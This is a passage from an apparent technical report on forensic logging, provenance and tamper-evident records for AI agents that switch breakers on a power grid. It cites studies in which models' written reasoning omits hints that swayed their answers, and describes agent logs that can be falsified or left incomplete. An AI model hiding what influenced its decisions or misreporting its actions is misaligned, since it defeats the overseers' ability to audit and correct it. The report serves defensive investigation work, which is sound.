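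Investigators also have to find the relevant entry among millions. A shared command identifier helps with this too, because it lets them start from the breaker and work back to a single trace.

### Confidential data and vendor secrets

An action log would be valuable to an attacker because it could contain the names of critical breakers, the agent's operating limits and the identities of operators. Surapani and colleagues point out that a complete log can also contain personal data and details of access tokens. They suggest encrypting selected fields, limiting access to particular purposes and managing how long the data is kept.

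Some of these measures barely hinder investigators. The log can hold a certificate's serial number without the secret key, and it can identify the operator by a code if the utility stores the list of names elsewhere. Removing the tool's arguments would hinder investigators much more, because they cannot match an entry with the SCADA log if it omits the breaker's name. For control commands, encrypting the arguments and restricting who can decrypt them is safer than deleting them, provided that the utility keeps the decryption keys for as long as it keeps the log.

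A utility's own gateway can record an agent's certificate, the requested action and the reply without access to the vendor's prompts or code. The utility can use these records to trace the origin of a command while largely avoiding a dispute with vendors, who may object that detailed logs would reveal how their products work. However, if a vendor runs several sub-agents in its own cloud behind one certificate, the gateway can identify the product but not the sub-agent that chose the command.

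The utility would need the vendor's cooperation to go further, and should secure it before signing the contract. CISA recommends that contracts require vendors to give explicit details of a product's AI features, and that cloud contracts set out responsibilities for incident response and audit. A utility could also require the vendor to keep the sub-agents' logs for a fixed period and hand them over after an outage. A smaller utility that cannot obtain such terms can still put its own gateway between the product and the SCADA server.

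## Recording why an agent acted

Decision provenance links an agent's decision to its inputs. Investigators can follow these links to see what the switching agent had read before it asked for breaker 12 to open and how that led to the command, which an action log does not show. Determining which inputs caused the decision is harder than tracing them.

### The decision as a graph

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has published a general model of provenance called PROV. PROV describes a history as a graph with three types of node. An entity is a piece of data, such as a voltage reading. An activity is something that happens, such as a tool call. An agent is the person, organisation or software responsible for an activity. Links with fixed names join the nodes. For example, `used` connects an activity to the data it read, and `wasGeneratedBy` connects data to the activity that produced it.

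*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the provenance model to AI agents. It treats each tool call and each call to the AI model as a separate activity, and each prompt and response as an entity. A tool call links to the model calls that informed it. Each model call links to its prompt and to the AI model's name, provider and settings.

The hypothetical outage shows how investigators could use such a graph. Suppose step 17 of the morning's batch was to open breaker 12 if the voltage at the North substation rose above 144 kilovolts. The line was carrying little power that morning, and disconnecting a lightly loaded line can lower the voltage. At 13:41 the sensor's data link failed, and the SCADA server kept supplying the last value it had received, 145.2 kilovolts. By 14:03 the true voltage was 138 kilovolts and the line was carrying far more power.

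| Node | PROV type | Links back to |
|---|---|---|
| Command `c-81f04`, open breaker 12 | Entity | Breaker tool call |
| Breaker tool call, 14:03:07 | Activity | `switch-agent-3`; model call |
| Model call, 14:03:05 | Activity | Prompt; model version and settings |
| Prompt | Entity | System instructions; step 17; voltage result |
| Step 17 of batch 52 | Entity | Approval by `operator-114` at 08:41:10 |
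| Voltage result, 145.2 kilovolts | Entity | Voltage tool call |
| Voltage tool call, 14:03:02 | Activity | Reading stored on the SCADA server |
| Stored reading, measured at 13:41 | Entity | North substation sensor |

An investigator who follows the links back from the command finds that the agent acted on a reading that was 22 minutes old. The investigator can learn the reading's age only if the graph includes the time of measurement. If the tool returned only the number, the reading would appear to be five seconds old when the agent acted on it.

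The utility could also follow the links in the other direction, from the stale reading to every other decision that used it. Souza and colleagues include both kinds of search among their example queries, which they designed for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A language model helps choose the printer's settings for each layer, and each choice feeds into the next, so one error can spread through the whole part. They ran the queries on a workflow that imitates the printer's, because the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was not finished. Their software recorded only an identifier and a name for each agent. A utility that adopted it would have to add records of approvals and measurement times.

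*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 works on agent records, distinguishes what influenced an action from what supports it. The stale reading may have influenced the command, but it does not support it, because it is not evidence of the voltage at 14:03. The link in the graph shows only that the reading was in the prompt, along with perhaps 20,000 other tokens. The model might have made the same choice without the reading, so the link does not establish influence either.

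### What to freeze for a rerun

Investigators can test whether an incorrect voltage reading influenced the agent's decision by rerunning the decision with the correct voltage and checking whether the agent still opens the breaker. This test requires much more information for a language-model agent than for fixed control logic, and the utility has to save most of that information when the agent acts.

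| Item | What to save | What can change later |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, number format and the software that ran it | A product name may refer to a newer model |
| System instructions | Full text as sent | The utility or vendor may edit them |
| Context | Every message in order, including summaries and stored memories | The agent's software may shorten or delete old messages |
| Retrieved documents | The passages the model received | Somebody may revise the original document |
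| Tools | Descriptions, arguments and outputs, with measurement times | Nobody can take the same reading again |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, random seed and length limits | The vendor may change the defaults |

The simplest rerun repeats only the last model call. Investigators send the saved prompt with 138 in place of 145.2 and look at the response. Rerunning the whole task is more realistic, but the agent may then request a reading that it did not request on the day, which the log will not contain. A computer model of the network could supply an estimate. Either kind of rerun has to be cut off from the live SCADA server.

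Investigators need to rerun the agent to find out what it would have done if something had been different. If the utility saved the agent's response, they can find out what it decided without a rerun.

### Why the same input can give different output

Language models produce text one token at a time. For each position, the model gives every possible token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

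pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice. Suppose that "open" scores 2, "wait" scores 1 and all other tokens score far lower. At a temperature of 1, the agent opens the breaker 73% of the time. At 0.5, it opens it 88% of the time, and at zero the software always picks the token with the higher score. Saving the random seed should in principle make the choices repeatable at any temperature.

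*CoRun* (2026) notes that a model can produce different text even with the same prompt, settings and seed, and in practice this often happens. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A server handles many requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. When two tokens have almost equal scores, this tiny difference can decide which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ too. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) credits Thinking Machines Lab with showing, in September 2025, that batch size is the main reason output varies at a temperature of zero.

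If the voltage agent uses a shared cloud model, its decision could therefore depend on how many other customers were using the service at 14:03:05. The utility could not determine that number from its own logs.

Engineers can remove this source of variation with batch-invariant software, which adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, but it is slower. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, an optimised version has an overhead of about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which a server was handling 11 requests and only one needed repeatable output. All 11 had to use the slower method, and the server's total output fell by 56%. *CoRun* measured slowdowns of up to 36 times for matrix multiplication, which is only one operation in the system.

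Newer designs are meant to avoid most of this overhead. *LLM-42* generates text at normal speed, checks it in a repeatable way and redoes any part that differs. Only requests that need repeatable output go through the check, so the overhead depends on how many there are. *CoRun* pads and schedules batches so that full batch invariance is unnecessary. A utility that runs its own model could use either approach. It could also process the agent's requests one at a time, on the same hardware and software as before, since a single agent that checks the network once a minute does not need a fast server. If the utility uses a cloud model, the vendor decides how requests are processed.

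None of this helps if the vendor has silently updated the model or retired it, since customers sometimes lose access to retired models. As a precaution, the utility can record the exact version that answered each call. Xu and Gao (2026) did this in their experiments for *Auditing Failure Attribution*, noting that a snapshot labelled 0813 had answered their writing requests to DeepSeek V4 Pro. But a version label only identifies the model, so to rerun it 120 days later, the utility also needs a copy of the weights or a contract that obliges the vendor to keep one.

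When an exact rerun is impossible, investigators can repeat the decision many times with each reading and compare how often the agent opens the breaker. If it did so in 90 of 100 reruns with the stale reading and in 4 of 100 with the correct one, they would have good evidence that the stale reading influenced the decision. They still could not be certain that it was decisive in the actual incident, because the agent sometimes opened the breaker with the correct reading too.

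### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The voltage agent might have written that the voltage was 145.2 kilovolts, that this exceeded the limit and that step 17 therefore applied. Investigators can treat this as the reason for the command only to the extent that models faithfully report what influenced them. Researchers have tested this mostly with hints.

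In a typical experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it. The researchers then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment of this kind, when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

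*Lie to Me* (2026) describes a more favourable early study, which found three reasoning models (models trained to reason at length before answering) substantially more faithful than ordinary models, although it used only hints that appealed to a user's opinion. The paper also describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it to see whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after researchers corrupt its reasoning, the answer probably did not depend on that reasoning. Faithfulness varied with the model and the task in these experiments, so a utility cannot assume that a result from exam questions applies to switching decisions.

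By 2026, researchers were also comparing models' reasoning with their final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 12 open-weight reasoning models, 498 questions and six types of misleading hint, including flattery, leaked metadata and information the model should not have had. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested, the reasoning text referred to the hint but the answer shown to the user did not. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. The models might have picked some of these wrong answers without a hint, so not every case is necessarily a concealed influence.

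A utility should save the agent's reasoning text as well as its final message, since an influence on the agent may appear in the reasoning but not in the message. If the agent runs on a vendor's model, the contract has to guarantee access to the full reasoning text, because some vendors give customers only a summary.

Even the full text of an agent's reasoning is more useful as a lead than as proof of why the agent acted. If it cites a reading of 145.2 kilovolts, investigators can look for that reading in the tool outputs and then rerun the decision without it. If it omits an instruction that an attacker planted in a maintenance note, the instruction may still have affected the decision, so investigators have to search the prompt itself.

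Some proposals for logging agents largely overlook this difference. ASIS International's *How to Set-Up Your Reasoning Forensics Black Box*, written for security managers, recommends recording the policy the agent cited for each important decision, the top three alternatives it discarded and the probability that the decision would succeed. It treats these entries as a record of the agent's intent, but if they come from the model's own account, they have the same weakness as any other written reasoning. The proposal also calls for a hash, or digital fingerprint, of every outside file the agent took in during the ten minutes before the decision. The hash is stronger evidence because ordinary software can compute it without relying on the agent's account, but investigators can use it only if somebody also kept the file.

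A utility could also restrict the agent so that its stated reason has to be the real one. *Lie to Me* describes a method in which a model translates a problem into a short program, which ordinary software then runs to get the answer. The voltage agent could write a rule such as "if the voltage exceeds 144, open breaker 12", and the gateway could evaluate it. Investigators could then read exactly why the command went out, although not why the agent wrote that rule. The method does not work for tasks too open-ended to translate into code, but many switching decisions are simple enough.

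### Finding the faulty step in a complete log

Even if the utility saved everything, investigators would still have to find the step where the decision went wrong. Researchers have used logs of failed AI tasks to measure how hard this is.

The best-known collection, the Who&When benchmark of 2025, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The person or model being tested reads a log and has to name the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best methods in the original experiments named the right agent in 53.5% of runs but the exact step in only 14.2%.

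Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted five recent commercial models directly. The models found the exact step in 43% to 52% of the short logs, which average nine steps, and in 25% to 39% of the long ones, which average 29. The long-log percentages are consistent with a sample of 28 runs, in which one run would change the result by almost four points.

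Accuracy depends on the method as well as the model. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model first work out which steps used the results of which earlier steps, then trace the error through that graph. Across all 184 runs, this method found the exact step in 52.7% of runs and the right agent in 72.3%. The same model found the step in only 17.9% of runs when it read the whole log at once. DeFA has to infer the dependencies from the text, whereas a utility with a provenance graph would already have many of them on record. That may make the search easier, but Deng and colleagues did not test this.

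Methods for locating the decisive error are much less accurate in longer logs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs from software, travel-planning and web tasks, averaging 156 steps each. Half of the decisive errors came at least 48 steps before the end. The best method found the exact step in 24.1% of runs and came within five steps in 37.4%. It named the responsible role in 51.1%, but always guessing the most common role for each type of task would have been right in 40.3%.

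Some published scores are far higher because researchers planted the errors. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures, each made by replaying a successful run exactly up to some point and then injecting a mistake, so the right answer is known. But the injection may leave traces. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple text classifier that found 90.9% of the planted errors but only 27.1% of the natural ones in another benchmark, TraceElephant.

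| Benchmark | Failures | Average steps | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro (planted errors) | 12,326 | 7.5 | 90.9% on text logs (Duan and colleagues) |
| Who&When | 184 | 22 | 52.7% (Deng and colleagues) |
| TraceElephant | 220 | About 27 | 33.3%, with reruns |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | 156 | 24.1% (Zhang and colleagues) |

Xu and Gao showed that planted errors can inflate a score. In two of the systems in *Who&When Pro*, a classifier that read each step's reasoning in isolation identified the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs, whereas a real investigation requires comparing the step with the rest of the log. In one of the two systems, the agent's written reasoning also stopped immediately after the planted error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on that system's labels scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible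 reasoning to the later steps. A vendor that advertises a diagnostic tool with 90% accuracy should therefore have to say whether the errors in its test were natural or planted.

In these experiments, saving the agents' inputs and configuration also helped locate failures much more than being able to rerun the agents. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, built TraceElephant from 220 natural failures and saved the agents' inputs and configuration as well as their outputs. Their method found the exact step in 30% of runs with the full record, but in only 17% without the inputs and configuration. Letting the method rerun the system from a suspected step raised its accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%.

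### When investigators disagree

These accuracy figures depend on each failure having one correct answer, but human experts often disagree about what it is. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of people who had independently read the same log. The two people chose the same step in only 40.3% of pairs, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experienced engineers marked every step that had contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one engineer marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. The paper argues that benchmarks that accept only one answer make models look worse than they are, because a model may choose a different step that an expert would also have accepted. But this cannot explain all of the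 errors, since people who disagree may also be wrong.

*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports much higher agreement, with at least two of three annotators choosing the same error in 98.2% of customer-service runs and 91.9% of software runs. This standard is easier to meet than agreement between a given pair, and the tasks and instructions also differed.

Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of the decisive step. Zhang and colleagues look for the earliest serious error that nobody repaired. Chen and colleagues look for the point at which failure became inevitable, so they blame a later component if it was supposed to catch the error and missed it. Suppose the gateway in the hypothetical outage was supposed to reject readings more than five minutes old. Under the first definition, the decisive step is probably the tool call that returned the stale voltage as if it were current. Under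 the second, it is the gateway's failure to stop the command. Engineers working from the same log would therefore investigate the sensor interface or the gateway, depending on which definition they used.

Unlike the people and models in these experiments, investigators of an outage usually know which command did the damage, so they can work backwards from it instead of searching the whole log. A diagnostic model could suggest which earlier steps to examine first. Because models and experts often miss or dispute the exact step responsible, at least two people should then review the log independently, using a definition of that step agreed beforehand. They should test their preferred explanation by changing only the suspected input in a rerun.

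## Making logs and measurements tamper-evident

Investigators who trace the 14:03:07 command to a stale voltage reading rely on log entries that somebody may have changed after they were written. On many computers, a program that can add a line to a log can also rewrite existing lines. An intruder might do this to hide a break-in, or an employee to hide a mistake.

Operating systems reduce the risk of log tampering with strict permissions and append-only files, which ordinary programs can add to but not overwrite. Pirch and colleagues found that most AI agents keep a simple log file without this level of protection. Acting as an attacker who could only exchange messages with the agent, they tried to tamper with the logs of four agents and succeeded with three. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 frameworks for building agents and found that none kept a record an outsider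 could check without trusting the framework's own software.

Reading records carefully is a poor substitute for such a check. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 agent records and mixed the altered copies with the originals. The best AI reader flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% and 10%, respectively.

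### Chaining entries together

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint, which is 32 bytes long for the commonly used SHA-256. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second entry with the same one.

In a hash chain, each fingerprint also covers the previous one. *CUSTOS* (2026), a design for forensic logging, uses this formula, where ∥ means "joined to":

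hᵢ = SHA-256(recordᵢ ∥ hᵢ₋₁)

In a simplified chain, each log entry has a code number. To get an entry's fingerprint, we add its code to the previous fingerprint, square the sum and keep the last three digits. For the first entry, we use zero as the previous fingerprint. If the first fingerprint is 681 and the second entry's code is 12, then (681 + 12)² = 480,249, and the second fingerprint is 249.

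| Entry | Code | Original fingerprint | Recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read voltage | 41 | 681 | 681 |
| 2. Open breaker 12, changed to breaker 13 | 12, changed to 13 | 249 | 636 |
| 3. Read breaker status | 30 | 841 | 556 |
| 4. Report to operator | 55 | 816 | 321 |

If somebody changes breaker 12 to breaker 13, an auditor who recalculates the second fingerprint gets 636, but the log contains 249. Replacing 249 with 636 only moves the mismatch to the third entry. If an attacker replaces all three fingerprints, the chain has no mismatch, and the auditor can detect the change only by comparing the final fingerprint with a copy of the original, 816, kept where the attacker could not reach it.

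The auditor also needs to know how many entries the log should contain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI that designs genomes, explains that the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so checking the chain won't reveal that entries were cut from the end. A broken chain also doesn't identify who changed the log. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates detecting a change from establishing who was responsible for it, which requires other evidence, such as records of who had access to the file.

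### Keys that protect earlier entries

Computing each fingerprint with a secret key prevents anyone without the key from recalculating the chain. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested this on short logs with five kinds of tampering, including deleted and reordered entries, and detected all 500 attempts. However, the logging program needs the key to write new entries, so if the key never changes, an attacker who takes over the program can use the key to rewrite the log from the beginning.

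The cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a remedy in 1999, in which the key changes after every entry. In simplified form:

tagᵢ = HMAC(Kᵢ, recordᵢ ∥ tagᵢ₋₁)

Kᵢ₊₁ = SHA-256(Kᵢ)

HMAC is a standard way to calculate a fingerprint with a key. After writing each entry, the program uses SHA-256 to calculate the next key from the current one, then erases the current one. An auditor who holds the first key can derive all the others and check the whole log. SHA-256 can't practically be reversed, so an attacker who takes over at entry 5,000 gets that entry's key but none of the 4,999 before it.

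The attacker can still delete the most recent entries or write false ones from then on. Anyone with the first key could forge the entire log, so the utility should give that key to somebody who cannot write to the log.

### Proving one entry among a million

To check one entry against the end of a hash chain, an investigator has to work through every entry after it. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. The logging program takes the fingerprints of the entries, joins them in pairs and calculates a fingerprint for each pair. It repeats this until only one value, the root, is left. For four entries with fingerprints a, b, c and d:

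root = H(H(a ∥ b) ∥ H(c ∥ d))

To prove that the second entry is in the log, the utility supplies the entry, a and H(c ∥ d). The investigator calculates b from the entry, combines the values and compares the result with a copy of the root from an independent source. This inclusion proof needs one fingerprint for each level of the tree, so for n entries:

proof size = 32 bytes × log₂ n, with the logarithm rounded up

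A million entries need 20 levels (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), and the proof is 640 bytes long. The voltage agent would make a million tool calls in about 69 days. The utility could then prove that the breaker command was among them without disclosing the others.

### Storing evidence out of reach

All these checks need a trustworthy copy of a fingerprint or key. Anchoring means placing the latest fingerprint somewhere the log's owner does not control. A time-stamping authority, for example, adds the time to the fingerprint and signs both. The fingerprint can also go in a transparency log, a public Merkle tree that anyone can audit, like those that record website certificates. Another option is a public blockchain, a list of records that many independent computers extend together so that none can rewrite it alone. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that outsiders still have to trust the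 operator if the operator runs the append-only log.

A 32-byte fingerprint of a large batch of log entries reveals practically nothing about them, so a utility could safely send it to its regulator or a neighbouring utility. But nobody can recover the entries from the fingerprint, so after an attack like those in Poland, which erased the logs on several controllers, it would prove only that a log had existed.

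The utility therefore also needs copies that an attacker cannot delete. Write-once storage blocks changes and deletions until a set date. In the hypothetical outage, a 90-day lock would have expired a month before anyone asked whether AI was involved. Some products let an administrator shorten the lock, so a utility should check for this before buying.

Logs can leave the OT network through a data diode, a one-way link with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Nobody outside can send a command in through it, and an intruder inside the OT network cannot use it to log in to the archive, because logging in requires replies. The sender gets no confirmation that an entry arrived, so it numbers the entries and may send each one several times, and the archive checks for gaps in the numbering. A utility could use this arrangement to help meet its duty under the NERC standard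 CIP-015 to protect network-monitoring data.

### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype recorder for AI agents that combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and blockchain anchoring. Each entry has much the same fields as the sample record for the breaker command, plus the information sources and software versions. The recorder omits the model's reasoning by design, partly because vendors may prohibit customers from logging it, so a utility that wanted the reasoning would have to store it separately.

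After every 100 entries, the recorder builds a Merkle tree with root M and links it to the previous batch:

Rₜ = SHA-256(Mₜ ∥ Rₜ₋₁)

Only R and a pointer to the previous value go on the blockchain. The entries can stay encrypted elsewhere, each with its own key, so the utility could decrypt three of them for an investigator without revealing the rest.

The prototype's developers tampered with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions and measured how often each layer of protection revealed the change.

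| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With blockchain anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing or deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presenting a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain alone missed changes to the last entry, because no later hash covered it. Only the anchors revealed a second version of the log, because each version is internally consistent. Without anchors, a utility could show one history to its regulator and another to its insurer.

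The protection added little delay. The median time to record an entry rose from 20.3 microseconds for a plain log to 47.6 microseconds. In the hypothetical outage, the gateway waited more than a thousand times as long, 80 milliseconds, for the SCADA server's reply. The slowest 1% of entries took about 30 milliseconds because recording them included closing a batch and signing its anchor, which a finished product could do in the background. The size of an entry rose from 272 to 512 bytes.

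Anchoring 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost about $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At the lower price, the voltage agent's 14,400 daily entries would cost 33 cents. But each batch would cover ten minutes of the agent's work, so an attacker who took over the recorder at 14:05 might still be able to rewrite the 14:03:07 entry before it was anchored. The utility could close the batch early after every breaker command, which would add about 46 cents a day for 200 commands.

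These results come mostly from artificial workloads on one computer, with only 38 events from real agents. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test time-stamping authorities or signed summaries as alternatives to a public blockchain, which they recommend mainly for disputes between parties who have not agreed in advance on whom to trust. A utility and its regulator can agree on that beforehand, so a time-stamping authority would probably be sufficient and simpler for them.

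### Entries lost under load

A log can lose entries without any attack. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested an architecture in which separate components plan, approve, carry out and audit an agent's actions, and record them in one append-only file. When the actions ran one after another, the file was complete. When two programs wrote to it at once, 9.66% of the records disappeared without warning. The loss rose to 21.93% with four programs and 31.32% with eight.

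Jing fixed this by adding a file lock, so that only one program could write at a time, and by having each program confirm that its record had reached the disk. No records were then lost in any test with up to eight writers, though each write took about 4.5 times as long. The software that read the file also silently skipped damaged lines, so it needed a separate check to count them.

If a utility calculated a hash chain over only the surviving records, the chain would still verify and the loss would go undetected. The gateway could number each command before any program tries to record it, so that gaps in the numbers would reveal missing records. Alternatively, a single program could write all the records, as in Agent Flight Recorder.

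Searching the log can also become slow. Finding the oldest record in a 50,000-line file took Jing 676 milliseconds, or 228 after improving the search. The voltage agent would write that many lines in three and a half days. If search time grows in proportion to the file, finding the oldest entry after 120 days would take about eight seconds, even with the improved search. An investigator could wait that long, but a gateway that had to look up an old approval before sending a command might not. An indexed database would avoid the problem.

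### Cyber Grid Guard

The same methods can protect evidence from the grid. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, built a system called Cyber Grid Guard that records measurements and device settings in substations. It copies the messages that relays and meters send, stores the data in an ordinary database and puts fingerprints of it on a private blockchain shared by several computers. *Supply Chain Management in the Cyber Grid Guard Framework* (Borges Hink, Werth and colleagues, 2023) reports that each fingerprint covers one minute of data, which keeps the blockchain small and fast. To check a minute of data, the software recalculates the fingerprint from the database and compares it with the one on the blockchain.

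The check works only if the utility keeps that minute's data unchanged. If the utility later compresses the data, as data historians do, the fingerprint will no longer match, even though nobody has tampered with the data.

Cyber Grid Guard also compares device settings with a stored baseline, every minute or at another chosen interval. In the earlier example, where an agent lowers a relay's pickup setting 60 days before the relay trips, investigators could use these comparisons to see which setting changed and roughly when, though not necessarily who or what changed it.

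Piesciorovsky, Hahn and colleagues (2023) showed in *Electrical Fault Detection, Power Quality, Distributed Energy Resource Use Cases* how changing one setting can falsify measurements. The relay in their test received a scaled-down copy of the line's current and multiplied it by 80 to get the true value. They changed the multiplier to 1, so a current of 100 amps would appear as 1.25 amps. The recorded current fell sharply, although the line was carrying as much as before.

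Thirty seconds later, the researchers simulated a fault. The relay still tripped the breaker, because it timed the trip from the scaled-down current, not the falsified reading. An investigator with only the relay's readings might have wondered why such a lightly loaded line had tripped. The fingerprints would have protected the false readings as well as they protect true ones. The evidence of the error was in the changed setting and the readings from other meters on the line.

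Biefeldt (2026), in *A cybersecurity tool built in Oak Ridge*, reported in June that a start-up called GridForge was licensing Cyber Grid Guard and planned to deploy it with utilities. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has also tried it in one of its own working substations, according to the laboratory's *ORNL-developed cybersecurity framework graduates from lab to electric grid*.

*Smart Contracts for Power Grid Applications* (Piesciorovsky, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of a newer version of the recording system, in which programs stored on the blockchain also controlled breakers between a wind farm and the grid, based on limits for voltage and power factor. Investigators of an outage at such a site would have to consider the recording system as a possible source of the breaker command.

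### Missing entries and stolen keys

A valid hash chain shows that nobody has changed the entries since the program wrote them, but not that they were true or complete when written. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a coding agent's software and then made the software falsify its own record. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had not written. All 28 falsified records passed the hash chain's verification.

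Records can also be incomplete when no one has tampered with them. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, as released. When the model requested several tool calls in one reply, the software rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Such omissions affected 19 of 28 runs, yet every record looked orderly.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that cryptography on an agent's own log cannot show that the log is complete. Suppose the log contains two authorised commands. In one possible history, the agent sent only those two. In another, it also sent a third, unauthorised command and did not log it. The log, its signatures and its anchors are identical in both cases, so no test that reads only the log can distinguish them.

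Investigators therefore need a second record that the agent does not write. Dai and colleagues kept one outside the agent's software and checked it and the agent's own record against each other. This check found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. A utility could compare its gateway and SCADA logs this way every day instead of waiting for an outage. It could also give the logs different administrators so that no one person can alter both.

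A mismatch between an agent's log and another system's record may reveal a missing entry without identifying the sender. In a worked example by Zhao, a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person may have used the same account. Investigators would face the same uncertainty with the shared account `svc-control`.

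An attacker who steals the signing key can write false entries that pass every check. *CUSTOS* claims to detect tampering only while the key is safe, and only for entries already anchored. Entries anchored before the theft remain reliable, because the thief cannot give a new fingerprint an old date. Later entries are in doubt, and the utility may not know exactly when the theft happened. A hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing the key, makes theft much harder, but an attacker who controls the gateway could still use the module to sign false entries.

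### Stuxnet and false readings

A log can also contain data that was falsified before it was recorded. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, attacked uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran by taking over their PLCs. One part of the malware recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges, so operators saw a plant that appeared to be running normally. The replayed readings would have passed a hash-chain check on the plant's historian, because a hash chain only detects changes made after data is recorded.

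One defence is for the sensor to sign each reading before it reaches the PLC:

signature = Sign(sensor's private key, value ∥ time ∥ counter)

A PLC without the key cannot sign a false value. The time and counter are necessary because an old reading would still carry a valid signature if replayed. In the hypothetical outage, the signed time would also have let the gateway detect that the voltage reading was stale and reject the command.

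A signature shows which sensor produced a reading, but a broken sensor will sign wrong values. Somebody could also interfere with the sensor physically, for example by warming a thermometer. *Secure Distributed Dynamic State Estimation in Wide-Area Smart Grids* (2019) makes a similar point about blockchains, which can secure stored data and communications but leave sensor readings vulnerable to attacks and faults.

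Investigators can test a reading against independent measurements and the laws of physics. In the simplest case, the current flowing into a junction must equal the current flowing out. If meters on the two outgoing lines show 60 and 40 amps, the incoming line must be carrying about 100. A relay that reports 1.25 for that line is wrong, even if its readings have valid signatures. Control centres already run software called state estimators, which make this kind of check by comparing many measurements with a model of the grid.

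Replayed readings may also be detectable because they repeat. Real measurements contain small random variations, so a 21-second pattern that repeats exactly is suspicious. At Natanz, separate instruments measuring pressure or vibration could have contradicted the replayed values. These instruments would have needed their own wiring and network, because an attacker who controls enough sensors can make all the false readings agree.

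### Old controllers

Signing at the source is hardest with old equipment. Relays and controllers often stay in service for 15 to 30 years, and engineers chose their processors and memory for the control task alone. *Secure Distributed Dynamic State Estimation in Wide-Area Smart Grids* describes meters as too limited for encryption or for storing a shared ledger. Borges Hink and colleagues chose software rather than special chips to check devices, because many grid devices have little processing power or storage.

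Signing each measurement fast enough is a problem even for newer equipment. Some substation instruments send 4,800 measurements a second, which leaves 208 microseconds to sign each one. A small processor without cryptographic hardware may need many milliseconds per signature. The device could sign one fingerprint per second covering all 4,800 measurements, but a receiver would have to wait up to a second to verify a measurement.

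According to Piesciorovsky and colleagues, a blockchain like Cyber Grid Guard's can make a new record available in less than 1,000 milliseconds. This delay is acceptable for evidence but too slow for protection messages, which have a 3-millisecond limit. Logging equipment should therefore work on a copy of the messages, so that the relay still trips on time if the logger is slow or fails.

If an old controller cannot sign its readings, a utility can install a small modern computer next to it to collect, sign and forward them. This protects the data from that computer onwards. An attacker could still falsify readings inside the controller or on the wire to the computer, so the computer should be in the same locked cabinet as the controller and, where possible, take some measurements directly from the sensors.

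A separate collector is also easier to update than the relay. A relay installed today may still be running in 2050, when its cryptography may no longer be secure, and changing its software can require a planned outage. The utility can replace the collector without touching the relay. If the utility keeps signed records for many years, it should also have them time-stamped again with a newer method before the old one becomes unsafe.

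## Evidence when the AI agent belongs to an intruder

A utility can give its own agents certificates, send their commands through a gateway and keep signed logs. These measures don't cover an intruder's agent, which runs on somebody else's computer and keeps no log for the utility. If the agent logs in with an employee's stolen password, the SCADA log will record its commands under that employee's account.

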